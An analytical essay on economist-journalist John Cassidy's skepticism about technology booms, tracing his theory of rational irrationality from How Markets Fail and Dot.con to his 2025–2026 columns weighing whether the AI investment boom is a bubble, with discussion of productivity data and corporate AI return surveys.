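# John Cassidy's skepticism about technology-driven economic stories, from the dot-com boom to AI

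## Cassidy's career and his theory of why markets go wrong

John Cassidy is a British-American journalist and economic historian. He has been a staff writer at The New Yorker since 1995 and writes its economics column, The Financial Page. He grew up in Leeds, earned degrees from Oxford, Columbia and New York University, and was business editor of The Sunday Times in London and deputy editor of the New York Post before he joined the magazine. His books are *Dot.con* (2002), on the Internet stock boom, *How Markets Fail* (2009), on economic theory and the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and *Capitalism and Its Critics* (2025), a history of capitalism's opponents. For more than 25 years he has doubted claims that a new technology will make investors rich and the economy more productive, first about the Internet and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI).

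Cassidy first challenged the idea of the New Economy, the belief, common in the late 1990s, that computers and the Internet had permanently raised growth and made old ways of valuing companies obsolete. This belief combined a claim about labor productivity with a claim about share prices, and each needs its own evidence. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, and over long periods it limits how fast living standards can rise. Cassidy regards the share prices of the late 1990s as a speculative bubble, in which prices rise far beyond what future profits can justify and keep rising because buyers expect to sell to someone else for more. Shareholders can lose money on a technology that raises productivity if competition passes the gains on to customers or if they paid too much for their shares.

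The idea of a bubble conflicts with the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that asset prices already reflect all available information about future values, so lasting mispricing should not occur. Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago developed the hypothesis in the 1960s. In *Gene Fama's Nobel Prize*, the economist John Cochrane (2013) derives this informational efficiency from competition. If news implied that a $100 share was worth $120, informed traders would buy it until the gap closed. Much of *How Markets Fail* is an argument about why that correction may not happen.

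### Utopian economics

Cassidy opens the book with an exchange from a congressional hearing on October 23, 2008, which the mathematician Michael Edesess reproduces in his review for Advisor Perspectives. Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, admitted that he had found "a flaw" in his ideology. He had trusted banks to protect their own shareholders. Cassidy calls such trust utopian economics, the belief that self-interest in free markets reliably produces good results for society, and he spends the first third of the book on its history.

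Cassidy outlined the argument plainly in December 2009 at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, where Joanne Myers introduced him; the transcript is Cassidy and Myers (2009), *How Markets Fail*. He starts with Adam Smith's pin factory, where specialization makes workers far more productive. Firms that make what people want earn profits and firms that make shoddy goods close, all without a central planner. Friedrich Hayek later explained this coordination by likening prices to a telecommunications system. When frost ruins a coffee crop, the price rises, and people who have never heard of the frost drink less coffee.

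Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put the idea into mathematics in the 1950s. The economist Robert Solow explains the result in *Hedging America*, his review of the book for The New Republic. An allocation of goods is efficient if no feasible change could make one person better off without making another worse off. A competitive market in equilibrium reaches such an allocation, but only under strict assumptions. There must be no monopoly power and no uncompensated side effects, and buyers and sellers must share the same information and act on it rationally. This definition of efficiency also doesn't take inequality into account, so an economy with one fabulously rich person and a great many poor ones can be efficient.

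Cassidy does not dispute the theorem or Smith, and he told his Carnegie audience that free markets are "all good in their own place." He objects to the Chicago school applying these ideas to finance. Robert Lucas did so with rational expectations, the hypothesis that people make no systematic errors in forecasting, and Fama with efficient markets. In her review of the book for Commonweal, Margaret O'Brien Steinfels quotes Cassidy's remark that the notion of rational, self-correcting financial markets is only about forty years old. She notes that Smith himself wanted government to regulate banks.

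### The economists of market failure

Cassidy contrasts this tradition with what he calls "reality-based economics," which is largely the mainstream Keynesian economics he learned as a student. In a chapter that the Boston radio station WBUR published with *Does Wall Street Fuel The Economy Or Drain It?* (2010), he names the concepts he thinks explain the most and the economists behind them.

Cassidy takes the idea of the externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction, from Arthur Pigou. Pigou's example was a steam train whose sparks set fire to the woods beside the track. The ticket price covers the railway's costs but not the damage to the woods, so it is too low even though neither the railway nor the passengers have made a mistake. Cassidy treats global warming as the same problem on a larger scale. He adds cases in which one side of a bargain knows more than the other,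 such as George Akerlof's market for used cars, where only the seller knows about the faults.

The part of Cassidy's theory that matters most for stock booms comes from John Maynard Keynes. Keynes compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which the prize goes to the reader who picks the most popular face. A sensible contestant ignores his own taste and guesses which face the others will pick, and a cleverer one guesses what the others expect the most popular choice to be. An investor who plans to sell in six months is in the same position, since his return depends on what other people will pay then.

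Cassidy takes the idea of "disaster myopia" from Hyman Minsky: the habit of discounting a catastrophe because none has happened lately. He also draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge probabilities by resemblance, so that after a few years of rising house prices, the rise seems certain to continue. Cassidy admits that these ideas do not form a complete theory. He writes that reality-based economics basically amounts to the view that things are complicated and that no one theory can explain everything. Solow thought the name "tendentious," because some of what economists know about markets that work well is also based on reality.

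### Rational irrationality

The book's central idea is rational irrationality, Cassidy's term for behavior that makes sense for each person but produces a bad result for the group. He illustrates it with London's Millennium Bridge, a comparison he credits to the economist Hyun Song Shin in a New Yorker passage quoted in Isegoria's *Capitalism and financial crashes*. When the new footbridge began to sway, each walker adjusted his step to keep his balance. These adjustments brought the walkers into step with one another, which made the bridge lurch.

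Some invented figures show how this works in a stock market. Suppose most funds keep 30 percent of their money in technology shares, but one manager avoids them, with good reason to think they cost twice what they are worth. Technology shares rise 40 percent a year for two years, while everything else rises 5 percent. The other funds earn 15.5 percent a year and turn $100 into about $133, while the cautious manager turns $100 into about $110 and loses half of the fund's clients as a result. If every fund began with $10 billion and charges 1 percent a year, the cautious manager now collects about $55 million in fees and each rival about $133 million. In the third year, technology shares fall by 60 percent and everything else again rises 5 percent. The rivals' $133 shrinks to $114, and the cautious manager's $110 grows to nearly $116. The manager was right about technology shares but had already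 lost half the clients before they fell.

So it made sense for the manager to buy, even at the wrong price. A fund loses far more clients when it lags alone than when it falls along with its rivals. Each manager who gives in also adds to demand, which raises the price and makes it harder for the rest to hold out. An outsider could try to correct the price by borrowing technology shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. But someone who sold $100 worth at the start would owe $196 after two years, and would need enough cash to last until the crash cut the debt to $78.

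Cassidy can therefore distrust a market price without calling investors stupid. Everybody in the example may know that the shares are too expensive. But the price depends on what managers must do to keep their clients as well as on what they believe about profits, so it is a mistake to read it as a pure forecast of profits. Cassidy said at the Carnegie Council that Hayek was right that prices are signals, but that in a bubble they can be the wrong signals.

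The last third of the book applies the theory to the crisis. In the Carnegie Council talk, Cassidy found "an element of truth" in each rival explanation. Greed is always present on Wall Street, so it cannot explain the timing of the collapse. On the government's push to widen home ownership, he estimated that about 10 percent of subprime bonds were linked to the Community Reinvestment Act, a law meant to encourage lending in poor neighborhoods. He also disagreed with Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who stressed collective delusion. His own explanation was that lenders' incentives had changed. Lenders that held mortgages for 30 years cared whether borrowers could pay, but they stopped caring once they could sell the loans to Wall Street within weeks.

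His main example is Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup. In 2005 Citigroup's directors told Prince that the bank was falling behind its competitors and should take more risk. Cassidy thinks Prince would probably have lost his job if he had refused. In July 2007, when the subprime market was already faltering, Prince told the Financial Times, "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." Cassidy compares this to a passage in which Keynes likened investment to musical chairs, and concludes that Prince knew exactly what he was doing. The interview is less clear, because Prince also said that markets had become much better able to absorb a shock and that he did not think the dangerous point had come. These remarks suggest that he at least partly misjudged the risk, so his case fits Minsky's myopia about as well as it fits rational irrationality.

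Edesess makes the related complaint in Advisor Perspectives that Cassidy does not separate the errors psychologists study from the traps in which nobody makes an error. Edesess finds the traps a much more promising subject. Macmillan, the publisher, also blurs the two in its description of *How Markets Fail*, which derives rational irrationality from overconfidence, envy and copycat behavior. The distinction matters in practice because better information might cure a delusion but would not help the fund manager, who already has that information.

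The economist Bryan Caplan had used the phrase "rational irrationality" since 2000 for people's tendency to be less irrational when their errors hurt them more. In Econlib (2009), he objected that Cassidy had merely renamed the ordinary collective action problem. That is a fair comment on Cassidy's originality, but it doesn't refute the mechanism Cassidy described.

### The free-market objection

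Reviewers mostly praised the book, and it was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. Solow wrote in The New Republic that it should give a thoughtful reader "a lasting immunity to erroneous free-market sloganeering," though he thought Cassidy gave in too easily to the journalist's instinct to present a battle of light against darkness.

Robert Murphy, an economist of the free-market Austrian school, was far more hostile in Mises Daily's *John Cassidy Fails in His Critique of Markets*. Responding to a radio interview about the book, he accused Cassidy of caricature. Murphy argues that defenders of markets claim only that self-interest very often serves the common good, and that they accept the need for rules but want private bodies to supply them. He cites Frank Knight's answer to Pigou about crowded roads, which was that a private owner would charge a toll exactly equal to the ideal tax, eliminating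 the supposed market failure. Murphy's complaint has some force against the interview, where Cassidy summarized the free-market case in a sentence, but less against the book, which devotes a third of its length to that case. Knight's remedy is also hard to apply to a stock boom, because nobody owns the general level of share prices and could charge people for pushing it up.

Murphy's other charge rests on Cassidy's concession to the interviewer that making taxpayers carry the banks' risks is "not a free market idea." In that case, Murphy replies, whatever failed in 2008 was not a free market. He argues that the Federal Reserve's cheap money fed the boom, that the expectation of rescue encouraged recklessness, and that the cure is to stop rescuing banks.

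Cassidy accepts much of this diagnosis. In a line from the book quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *How Markets Fail*, he calls easy money plus deregulation "a form of crony capitalism." He was still drawing the contrast in an EconoFact interview, *Capitalism Through the Centuries* (2026). A firm that makes bad golf clubs is likely to go out of business, he said, while the financial firms that inflated the mortgage bubble kept their profits and left taxpayers with the bill.

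He differs on the cure. In the chapter that WBUR published, he borrows the idea of a "doom loop" from two Bank of England economists, Andrew Haldane and Piergiorgio Alessandri. A government can promise in calm times not to bail out banks, but in a crisis it pays because a collapse would cost more than a rescue. Bankers foresee this and take bigger risks, which makes the next crisis more expensive and the promise never to pay again even harder to believe. Earlier, at the Carnegie Council, Cassidy had proposed a "casino" sector of banks that the law would leave to fail, and he doubted the critics who called that unrealistic. But by late 2010 he found it hard to believe that any administration would let Goldman Sachs go under, and he thought the real options were to break up the largest banks or greatly reduce their borrowing.

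The dispute over bailouts matters less for technology shares than for banks, because the fund manager's dilemma can arise without a government guarantee. Murphy and Cassidy partly agree that cheap money could still make the boom bigger. Murphy does not think that market prices are always right, either. A few weeks after his attack on Cassidy, he criticized Fama's defense of efficient markets, as he reports in Consulting by RPM's *Bursting Eugene Fama's Bubble* (2010). Both Murphy and Cassidy think that bubbles happen, but they disagree about the causes.

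### From possible to actual mispricing

Fama's position is harder to answer because he questions whether anyone can identify a bubble at all. In the Carnegie Council talk, Cassidy accepted that investors can rarely beat the market ("you can sign me up") but rejected the further claim that the market price is always right. These positions are compatible because, as the short seller's troubles show, a price can be much too high and still offer no safe way to profit from the error. As evidence of mispricing, he pointed to mortgage-related securities that had paid about half a percentage point more than Treasury bonds, when by his rough estimate they should have paid 15 points more.

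He gave that estimate after the crash, and Fama objects to identifying bubbles in hindsight. In a January 2010 interview quoted by the teaching site Fight Finance, Fama told Cassidy that most bubbles are "twenty-twenty hindsight." He argued that somebody is always warning that prices are too high, and people honor the warnings that come true and forget the others. When Cassidy asked whether he was saying that bubbles cannot exist, Fama answered that they "have to be predictable phenomena." The economist Scott Sumner defends this reply in TheMoneyIllusion's *Defending the indefensible*. Cassidy's theory doesn't require bubbles to be predictable, since nobody can tell when the other players will stop buying. This protects the theory from Fama's objection but makes it harder to check. Cassidy does offer one advance warning, bank balance sheets that grow by 20 or 30 percent a year, but it is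 a sign of a credit boom and would miss a stock boom that ran on little borrowed money.

By 2013 Fama was describing his differences with Shiller as narrow. In Marginal Revolution's *Interview with Eugene Fama* (2013), he says that they agree on the facts, including that returns are to some extent predictable, but disagree about whether the pattern is rational. He thinks the available evidence cannot settle that question. Judging a price wrong requires an estimate of the right price, which depends on a forecast of profits and on the return that investors require for bearing risk. Neither can be observed directly. Low returns after a period of high prices may mean that buyers were irrational or that they were content with low returns.

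The fund manager's story has the same gap. It assumes that technology shares cost twice what they were worth. If they had been cheap instead, a manager who avoided them would still have trailed by $23 after two years and lost the same clients. The pressure to buy exists in both sound and unsound booms, so an investor cannot use it to tell which kind is under way. For that, Cassidy needs evidence about particular companies, their earnings, and their share prices.

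## The dot-com crash as evidence about the AI boom

Cassidy had already gathered evidence of this kind in *Dot.con* (2002). In *The Books*, the blogger Sheila O'Malley reproduces a passage from it about Priceline, a website where travelers named the price they would pay for an airline ticket. In 1998, its first year, Priceline paid $36.5 million for tickets that it sold for about $35 million. Development and marketing brought its loss to more than $54 million. It also gave airlines share options worth almost $60 million, which used no cash but diluted the other shareholders. In March 1999 Priceline sold shares to the public at $16 each. They closed at $68 on the first day, which valued the company at almost $10 billion, about 285 times its sales and more than the combined value of United, Continental and Northwest Airlines.

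Fama could still reply that buyers expected enormous profits later. Nicholas Thompson mentions a case that is harder to defend in his review of the book for Washington Monthly. The electronics company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and kept 95 percent. Palm's market value soon far exceeded 3Com's. Anyone who bought 3Com was also buying most of Palm, so these prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth less than nothing, which no forecast of profits could justify.

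### How the bubble grew

Cassidy starts with a change in who owned shares. In figures quoted in Salon's *California scheming*, a review of the book, he writes that in 1983 the richest 1 percent of American households owned 90 percent of all stocks and about three in four households owned none. By 1998 almost half owned some, directly or through mutual funds, which pool many savers' money. Americans put $170 billion into stock funds in 1996 and 1997. The funds bought shares, prices rose, and the rise attracted more savings. Online brokers then made it easy for amateurs to trade from home.

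The new money made investors less choosy. Netscape, which made a web browser, went public in August 1995 without any profits, and its shares soared on the first day. Other start-ups followed its example. The financial journalist Gretchen Morgenson reported that almost two-thirds of the companies that went public in 1995 were profitable, compared with fewer than one in five of those that went public in the first quarter of 2000.

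Stock analysts might have warned the public, but they worked for banks that earned large fees from selling new shares. Mary Meeker of Morgan Stanley, the best-known Internet analyst, helped coach Priceline's executives for their presentation to investors. Peter Elkind reports in *Where Mary Meeker Went Wrong*, a Fortune article of May 2001, that when eBay chose Goldman Sachs to manage its 1998 offering, Meeker showed eBay's chief executive a draft of a glowing report on the company, then published it on the first day of trading. Seven months later eBay made Goldman share its next offering with Morgan Stanley. Meeker often said that 70 percent of Internet companies would end up below their offering price, but she never said which ones. At the time of Elkind's article, Meeker still recommended 13 of the 15 stocks she covered. Four she had never downgraded, including Priceline and Amazon, had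 fallen by 85 to 97 percent from their peaks.

Cassidy also blames Alan Greenspan for letting the stock market keep rising. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates early in 2000, investors' borrowing against their shares had already reached a 60-year high. Technology shares plunged that March and April.

### Whether Cassidy alleges a conspiracy

Thompson thinks that Cassidy describes a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money, and that he accuses a "selfishly-motivated cabal" of creating it on purpose. Salon's reviewer says Cassidy alleges no vast conspiracy. Thompson's reading fits the book's epigraph, Johnny Rotten's "Ever get the feeling you've been cheated?", which Publishers Weekly's *DOT.CON* quotes. It also fits part of the publisher's description on Goodreads' *Dot.Con* page, which includes Thompson's main quotation, about an "unscrupulous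 alliance" of promoters. But the description ends by saying that no one individual was responsible and that tens of millions of Americans took part.

Cassidy's writing supports Salon. He writes that financial success on Wall Street corrupts "people's judgment rather than their probity." He attributes Priceline's share price to what the historian Charles Mackay called the madness of crowds, in which people saw others making money and bought because prices were rising. Charles Mann, reviewing the book for The American Prospect, quotes its conclusion that the boom was "primarily a story of greed and gullibility on the part of the American public." So Cassidy alleges conflicts of interest and herd behavior, and the "con" in the title overstates his argument. In *Dot.Con*, a review for the technology site Slashdot, markwelch complained that he could not find the con.

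The British publisher's description, on World of Books' *Dot.Con* page, goes to the other extreme, saying that nothing irrational happened and that fund managers, analysts and journalists simply followed their own interests. This is close to what Cassidy later called rational irrationality, though it fits badly with "gullibility." Either way, his comparison with AI doesn't depend on fraud, because investors can also follow one another into honest companies.

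### Amazon as a test of his judgment

Cassidy was less successful at telling which companies would last. He joked in the book that Amazon had its own law: "the more money it took in, the more money it lost." But James Glassman (2002) pointed out in *The Dot.Con con game* that Amazon had announced its first quarterly profit, of $5 million, in January 2002, before the book went on sale. Glassman thought Amazon could fairly soon earn $1 billion a year, and he accused Cassidy of treating the whole technology boom as a con.

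Cassidy was right about the share price, at least for people who bought late. By Glassman's figures, Amazon shares fell from a peak of $113 to $5.50, which turned $10,000 invested at the peak into less than $500. Yet even at the low, someone who had bought at the initial public offering in 1997 still had more than three times their original investment.

Cassidy mistakenly extended his doubts about the shares to the technology. A Goodreads reviewer quotes him as writing that the Internet was not, after all, a "disruptive technology" that would destroy companies selling books in stores or printing news on paper. He also wrote that Barnes & Noble's website was taking market share from Amazon. By 2026 he was citing Amazon as the optimists' classic example of a company that lost money for years and then made a fortune.

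Salon's reviewer suggests that Cassidy may have made this mistake because he never really understood the programmers and financiers of Northern California, though he tried to understand Greenspan's ideas. Mann also found almost no firsthand reporting from Silicon Valley. The book has basic errors about computers, too. Thompson and markwelch both point out that Cassidy says the Altair, a 1975 computer, was named after a character in *Star Wars*, a 1977 film. He also gives Priceline's first-day rise as 425 percent, but a move from $16 to $68 is 325 percent. A writer who judges start-ups mainly by their accounts will spot the problem with a company like Priceline, which sold tickets below cost, but will have more trouble judging one like Amazon, which was spending heavily to build a brand and a service that could later pay for themselves.

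Mann used the book's own data to argue that the crash was milder than Cassidy suggested. Of 244 Internet companies that had been public for at least two years by August 2001, 77, or about one in three, no longer existed as independent firms. According to business folklore, three-quarters of start-ups fail within two years. Mann admitted that the comparison is unfair, because the dot-coms had more capital and many of the remaining companies were barely surviving. Survival is also a poor measure of how shareholders fared, as Amazon's fall shows.

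### Nvidia's profits and the August 2025 column

Cassidy applied the comparison to AI in *Is the A.I. Boom Turning Into an A.I. Bubble?* (August 2025). Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI models, had just reached a value of $4.4 trillion, more than any other company. He set this against a March 2025 paper in which Goldman Sachs analysts denied that technology shares were in a bubble, arguing that profits had justified the rise in prices. They pointed to the "Magnificent Seven": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Between the first quarters of 2022 and 2025, Nvidia's revenue grew fivefold and its after-tax profit more than tenfold.

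This is a real difference from 1999, when investors were paying for companies like Priceline. But Nvidia's profits show only that other companies want its chips. According to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026), Nvidia sells more than 90 percent of the processors that large language models require, much as merchants sold picks and shovels in a gold rush. Nvidia can do well even if most of its customers make no money from AI, as long as they keep buying chips.

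Accounting rules also make profits look higher during a building boom. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years. The chipmaker counts the whole $10 billion as revenue this year, while the buyer deducts only $2 billion from its profit. The two companies' combined profits look healthy now, but the buyer must deduct the other $8 billion later, whether or not the chips earn anything.

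The market as a whole also looked expensive by the Shiller price-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. The ratio passed 40 in November 2025, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, which treats anything above 30 as a sign of speculative excess. But a ten-year average can make a company look expensive if its profits have just grown tenfold, because it includes the earlier years of much lower profits. The ratio had also been above 30 since December 2023, so anyone who sold then missed nearly two years of rising prices.

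### Who will pay for the data centers

In *The A.I. Industry Is Booming. When Will It Actually Make Money?* (May 2026), Cassidy asked how large the market for AI will be and which companies will profit from it. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had about 900 million users and took in about $10 a year from each, or $9 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 4 billion users and took in about $100 from each, or $400 billion. If OpenAI earned as much per user as Alphabet, it would take in $90 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the four main hyperscalers (giant cloud-computing companies), were spending more than $700 billion a year on AI, which is more than OpenAI would take in even if it matched Alphabet's total revenue.

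Comparing one year's sales with one year's construction is reasonable if the companies keep building at the same rate, even though a data center lasts for several years. Spread over five years, $700 billion of construction comes to $140 billion a year. If the companies spend $700 billion every year, by the fifth year they will be carrying five of these charges at once, or $700 billion a year. They also have to pay for electricity and staff.

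More seriously, a count of chatbot users leaves out most of what businesses pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells largely to businesses, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $30 billion a year, more than three times the ChatGPT figure. The comparison also leaves out what the hyperscalers earn by renting computers to other companies and by using AI to improve their own search engines and advertising.

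Anthropic's $30 billion and ChatGPT's $9 billion add up to $39 billion, still less than 6 percent of the hyperscalers' spending. How much this matters depends on growth. If the $39 billion tripled every year, it would pass $700 billion within three years. If it grew by 50 percent a year, it would take a little over seven, and many of today's chips would be obsolete by then. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 (Victor Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026), but no company can keep up that pace for long. Cassidy's figures therefore show how fast AI revenue has to grow, but they don't rule out growth that fast.

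His second question, about who profits, goes back to *Dot.con*. The only idea markwelch found original in the book was that the Internet might bring markets closer to perfect competition, in which goods sell at cost and nobody makes a profit. The same could happen to AI if several companies sell models that customers find interchangeable. Customers would gain a great deal, but the companies that paid for the data centers might never recover their money.

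Even then the spending might not be wasted. Cassidy draws on the economist and venture capitalist Bill Janeway, who calls a bubble productive if it ruins many investors but leaves useful assets behind, such as railways or fiber-optic cable. The idea fits AI less well because AI chips go out of date in a few years, while a railway can run for decades. The buildings, the power connections and what engineers learn will last longer than the chips.

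### What happened to his advice

In his August 2025 column, Cassidy suggested that investors sell some of their holdings. Nvidia's value rose to $4.9 trillion that October, so anyone who sold its shares immediately missed a gain of about 11 percent. By November 19, 2026, its value had fallen to $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was 18 percent below its level when Cassidy wrote the column.

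So far the advice looks good for Nvidia's shareholders, but it's weak evidence that he had identified a bubble. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in a scandal the week before, so some of the fall may have had little to do with demand for AI. Alina Maria Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US share indexes were also at seven-month lows. Advice to sell "some" shares is also hard to prove wrong, because it pays off partly whichever way prices move.

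Investors who act on an early warning can also miss large gains. Mann recalls that Barton Biggs of Morgan Stanley warned in 1996 that the market was approaching the conditions of 1929. Investors who ignored him and held an index fund had roughly doubled their money by early 2002, even after the crash.

Anthropic's share offering on November 19, 2026, provided mixed evidence. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares sold at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a first-day gain of 17 percent. That was much smaller than Priceline's 325 percent, though anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13 percent by the close. The valuation of about $1.75 trillion was roughly 58 times the $30 billion run rate, or less if revenue had grown since. Priceline's multiple was about five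 times as high.

In another respect, the AI boom has moved closer to the dot-com pattern. In 2025, Goldman defended the boom by pointing to companies with large profits. Anthropic lost $42 billion that year, Tangermann reports, and investors were already uneasy about how much the industry was borrowing for data centers. Whether Anthropic is another Priceline or another Amazon depends on how much of the money went into serving today's customers and how much into building models that will earn revenue later, which the size of the loss doesn't show.

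### If AI can do most jobs

More fundamentally, the comparison may fail because AI could become far more valuable than the Internet. Another New Yorker essay, *Is A.I. Actually a Bubble?* (December 2025), makes part of this case. Its author helped run a small web company as a student during the dot-com boom and remembers many businesses that didn't make sense. But the Internet's main uses, such as streaming and online shopping, were already broadly apparent by 2000, whereas AI is unfinished and researchers disagree about how capable it will become. The author also wrote that AI was better at helping people than at replacing them, a judgment that quickly became dated as the models improved.

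Some optimists go further and argue that if AI can soon do most jobs, its makers will be competing for the money that employers now spend on wages. Today's revenue would then be a poor guide to what those companies could earn, and heavy spending could make sense even while sales are small.

The usual reply is that a technology can succeed while its investors lose. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch give the example of the Radio Corporation of America, the leading radio company of the 1920s. Its shares rose from $43 in 1926 to $568 in September 1929 and fell to $15 in 1932. Radio was a great success, but even with dividends included, the shares did not regain their 1929 price until the 1960s, when the company made most of its money from television.

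Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI takes over work for which employers now pay $1 trillion a year. If AI companies can charge half of the old wages, they collect $500 billion. If competition drives the price down to a tenth, they collect $100 billion and their customers save $900 billion. The technology is equally capable in both cases, so the optimists also need a reason to think that prices will stay high. Prices might stay high if chips are scarce, or if one or two companies hold a lasting lead.

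The reply also has a limit, because shares can be underpriced as well as overpriced. Glassman cites the economist Robert Hall's calculation that each dollar invested in Microsoft in 1990 had a claim to $1.38 of after-tax earnings in 2000 alone. An investor who sees even a modest chance of a result like that can reasonably pay a price that will look foolish if the bet fails. The dot-com crash does little to help estimate that chance for AI, because hardly anyone in 1999 expected the Internet to do most people's jobs.

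## Productivity figures and company surveys as evidence about AI's value

If AI takes over much of people's work, labor productivity should rise, because the same output will require fewer hours. That makes national productivity figures a more direct test of the technology than share prices. But the figures can take a long time to reflect an invention. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Computing power had grown enormously, yet output per worker had stagnated for more than a decade. Economists call this the productivity paradox. In *The A.I.-Profits Drought and the Lessons of History* (August 2025), Cassidy recalls that some economists blamed managers who used computers badly, others thought computers mattered less than steam or electricity, and others suspected errors in the data. All of these explanations have returned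 in the debate about AI.

### Computers and the great inventions

Productivity growth sped up in the second half of the 1990s, and believers in the New Economy thought the paradox was over. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, disagreed. In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), he attributed the acceleration to technical progress in durable-goods manufacturing and to heavier investment in computers everywhere else. A worker with a better machine usually produces more, but the employer has to pay for the machine, so this is a smaller achievement than getting more from the same labor and equipment. Gordon compared the New Economy with the inventions of 1860 to 1900, which made possible what NBER's *The New Economy in Historic Perspective*, a summary of his paper, calls the "golden age" of American productivity, from 1910 to 1970.

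*Is the "New Economy" More Productive?*, an article in the left-wing economics magazine Dollars & Sense, reports two of his reasons. Online sales mostly replaced sales that shops would have made anyway, and faster computers did not help people type, read or think much faster. The article also reports that the government first estimated productivity growth in 1999 and 2000 at 3.4 percent, then cut the estimate to 2.6 percent when it had more complete figures.

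Cassidy wrote about the subject for The New Yorker in November 2000, before that revision. Dollars & Sense lists his article as "The Productivity Miracle," but other citations call it "The Productivity Mirage," which better fits his doubts and is probably correct. He later recalled a lunch in Chicago around that time where Gordon explained parts of his theory.

*Productivity Paradox 2.0*, a post on the technology blog Rough Type, quotes the researcher Andrew McAfee, who calls Gordon one of the last serious scholars to accept that information technology had raised American productivity. McAfee says Gordon "came around when the data showed him clearly" that it had. After growth slowed sharply in mid-2004, Gordon began to doubt the technology's future again.

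### The missing miracle of 2013

Cassidy returned to the question in *What Happened to the Internet Productivity Miracle?* (The New Yorker, 2013). Output per hour had grown by 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1996, by 2.75 percent from 1996 to 2000 and by 3.5 percent from 2001 to 2004. From 2005 to 2012, growth fell back to 1.5 percent a year, even though smartphones and social networks spread quickly.

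These differences matter because growth compounds. Output per hour growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is about 26 years at 2.75 percent and about 47 years at 1.5 percent. Cassidy gives 48 years for the slower rate, which is the result from the rule of 72, a shortcut that divides 72 by the percentage rate.

The optimists had expected another leap after 2004, and Cassidy comments, "It didn't happen!" He is right about the growth rate, but the fast years left a lasting gain. At his rates, output per hour rose by about 31 percent over the nine years to 2004, whereas it would have risen by about 14 percent at the old rate of 1.5 percent a year. Americans ended the period producing about 15 percent more per hour than the old trend implied, and they kept that advantage when growth slowed. The Internet may not account for all of that gain. But an argument about growth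 rates alone can miss that a technology can make a country considerably richer without permanently raising its growth rate.

Cassidy ruled out the recession that began in December 2007 as the explanation for the slowdown, because productivity growth had already been only 1.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2007. He took more seriously the possibility that official figures missed the value of new goods such as satellite navigation on phones. Syverson (2016) later tested that idea and found little support for it. The slowdown had occurred in dozens of countries. If statisticians were failing to count digital goods, it should have been larger in countries that made or used more information technology, but it was not.

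Gordon had offered a simpler explanation in 2012. He argued that great inventions usually replace human effort with something more powerful, while inventions since 2000 mostly gave people better ways to communicate and entertain themselves. Cassidy thought Gordon "surely has a point," and added that people now spent working hours posting pictures of their cats on Facebook.

Cassidy thought the optimists' strongest argument was probably that it was too soon to judge. He noted that Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine in 1712, but 65 years passed before Richard Arkwright used steam power in his Derbyshire cotton mill. Cassidy also quoted a reply to Gordon by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the technology magazine Wired. Kelly imagined economics students in 2095 explaining that Gordon had overlooked inventions already visible in 2012, including "cheap AI" and personal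 work robots.

Cassidy concluded that for now "the burden of proof lies with the optimists." This was reasonable after eight years of slow growth, and he expected productivity to pick up at least moderately as the economy recovered. But Kelly identified a weakness in the argument when he replied. Cassidy was using productivity figures, which reflect technology that firms already use, to judge a claim about future technology. Kelly's own forecast is no easier to check, since he put the verdict more than 80 years away.

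In August 2016 Cassidy returned to the productivity puzzle, considering mismeasurement, weak demand and Gordon's theory as explanations. He found some merit in each, and acknowledged that AI might eventually prove the pessimists wrong. In *Cassidy on the productivity puzzle* (2016), the economist Matias Vernengo praised the column, particularly its parable of a mover who replaces a donkey with a truck. The truck pays for itself only "if you can find enough customers." The same is true of AI, since a consulting firm that can write twice as many reports earns more only if clients buy the extra ones.

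### The 95 percent figure

By the summer of 2025, AI seemed to have produced its own paradox. Cassidy cites a survey by economists at Stanford, Clemson and the World Bank in which 45.6 percent of workers said they used AI tools. But a report by researchers associated with MIT's Media Lab found that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return."

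The researchers examined more than 300 public AI initiatives and announcements and interviewed more than 50 executives. They counted an investment as successful if the company had taken it beyond the pilot phase and could measure a financial return or a marked gain in productivity after six months. One manufacturer's chief operating officer told them that his company processed some contracts faster, "but that's all that has changed."

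The 95 percent figure is much less reliable than it sounds. Public announcements rarely say how much money a project made, and 50 executives are a small sample. If the success rate had come from the interviews alone, 5 percent would mean two or three companies. A project that saved money in its eighth month, or that saved time nobody recorded, would also count as a failure. Such a method can establish at most "no measurable return," which is different from "zero return."

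The report also leaves it unclear whether it is counting organizations or pilots. The quotation above refers to 95 percent of organizations, but another passage that Cassidy quotes says that 5 percent of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value. If each company ran ten pilots, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success, about 40 percent of companies would have at least one success. Most pilots could therefore fail even if a large minority of companies made money from AI.

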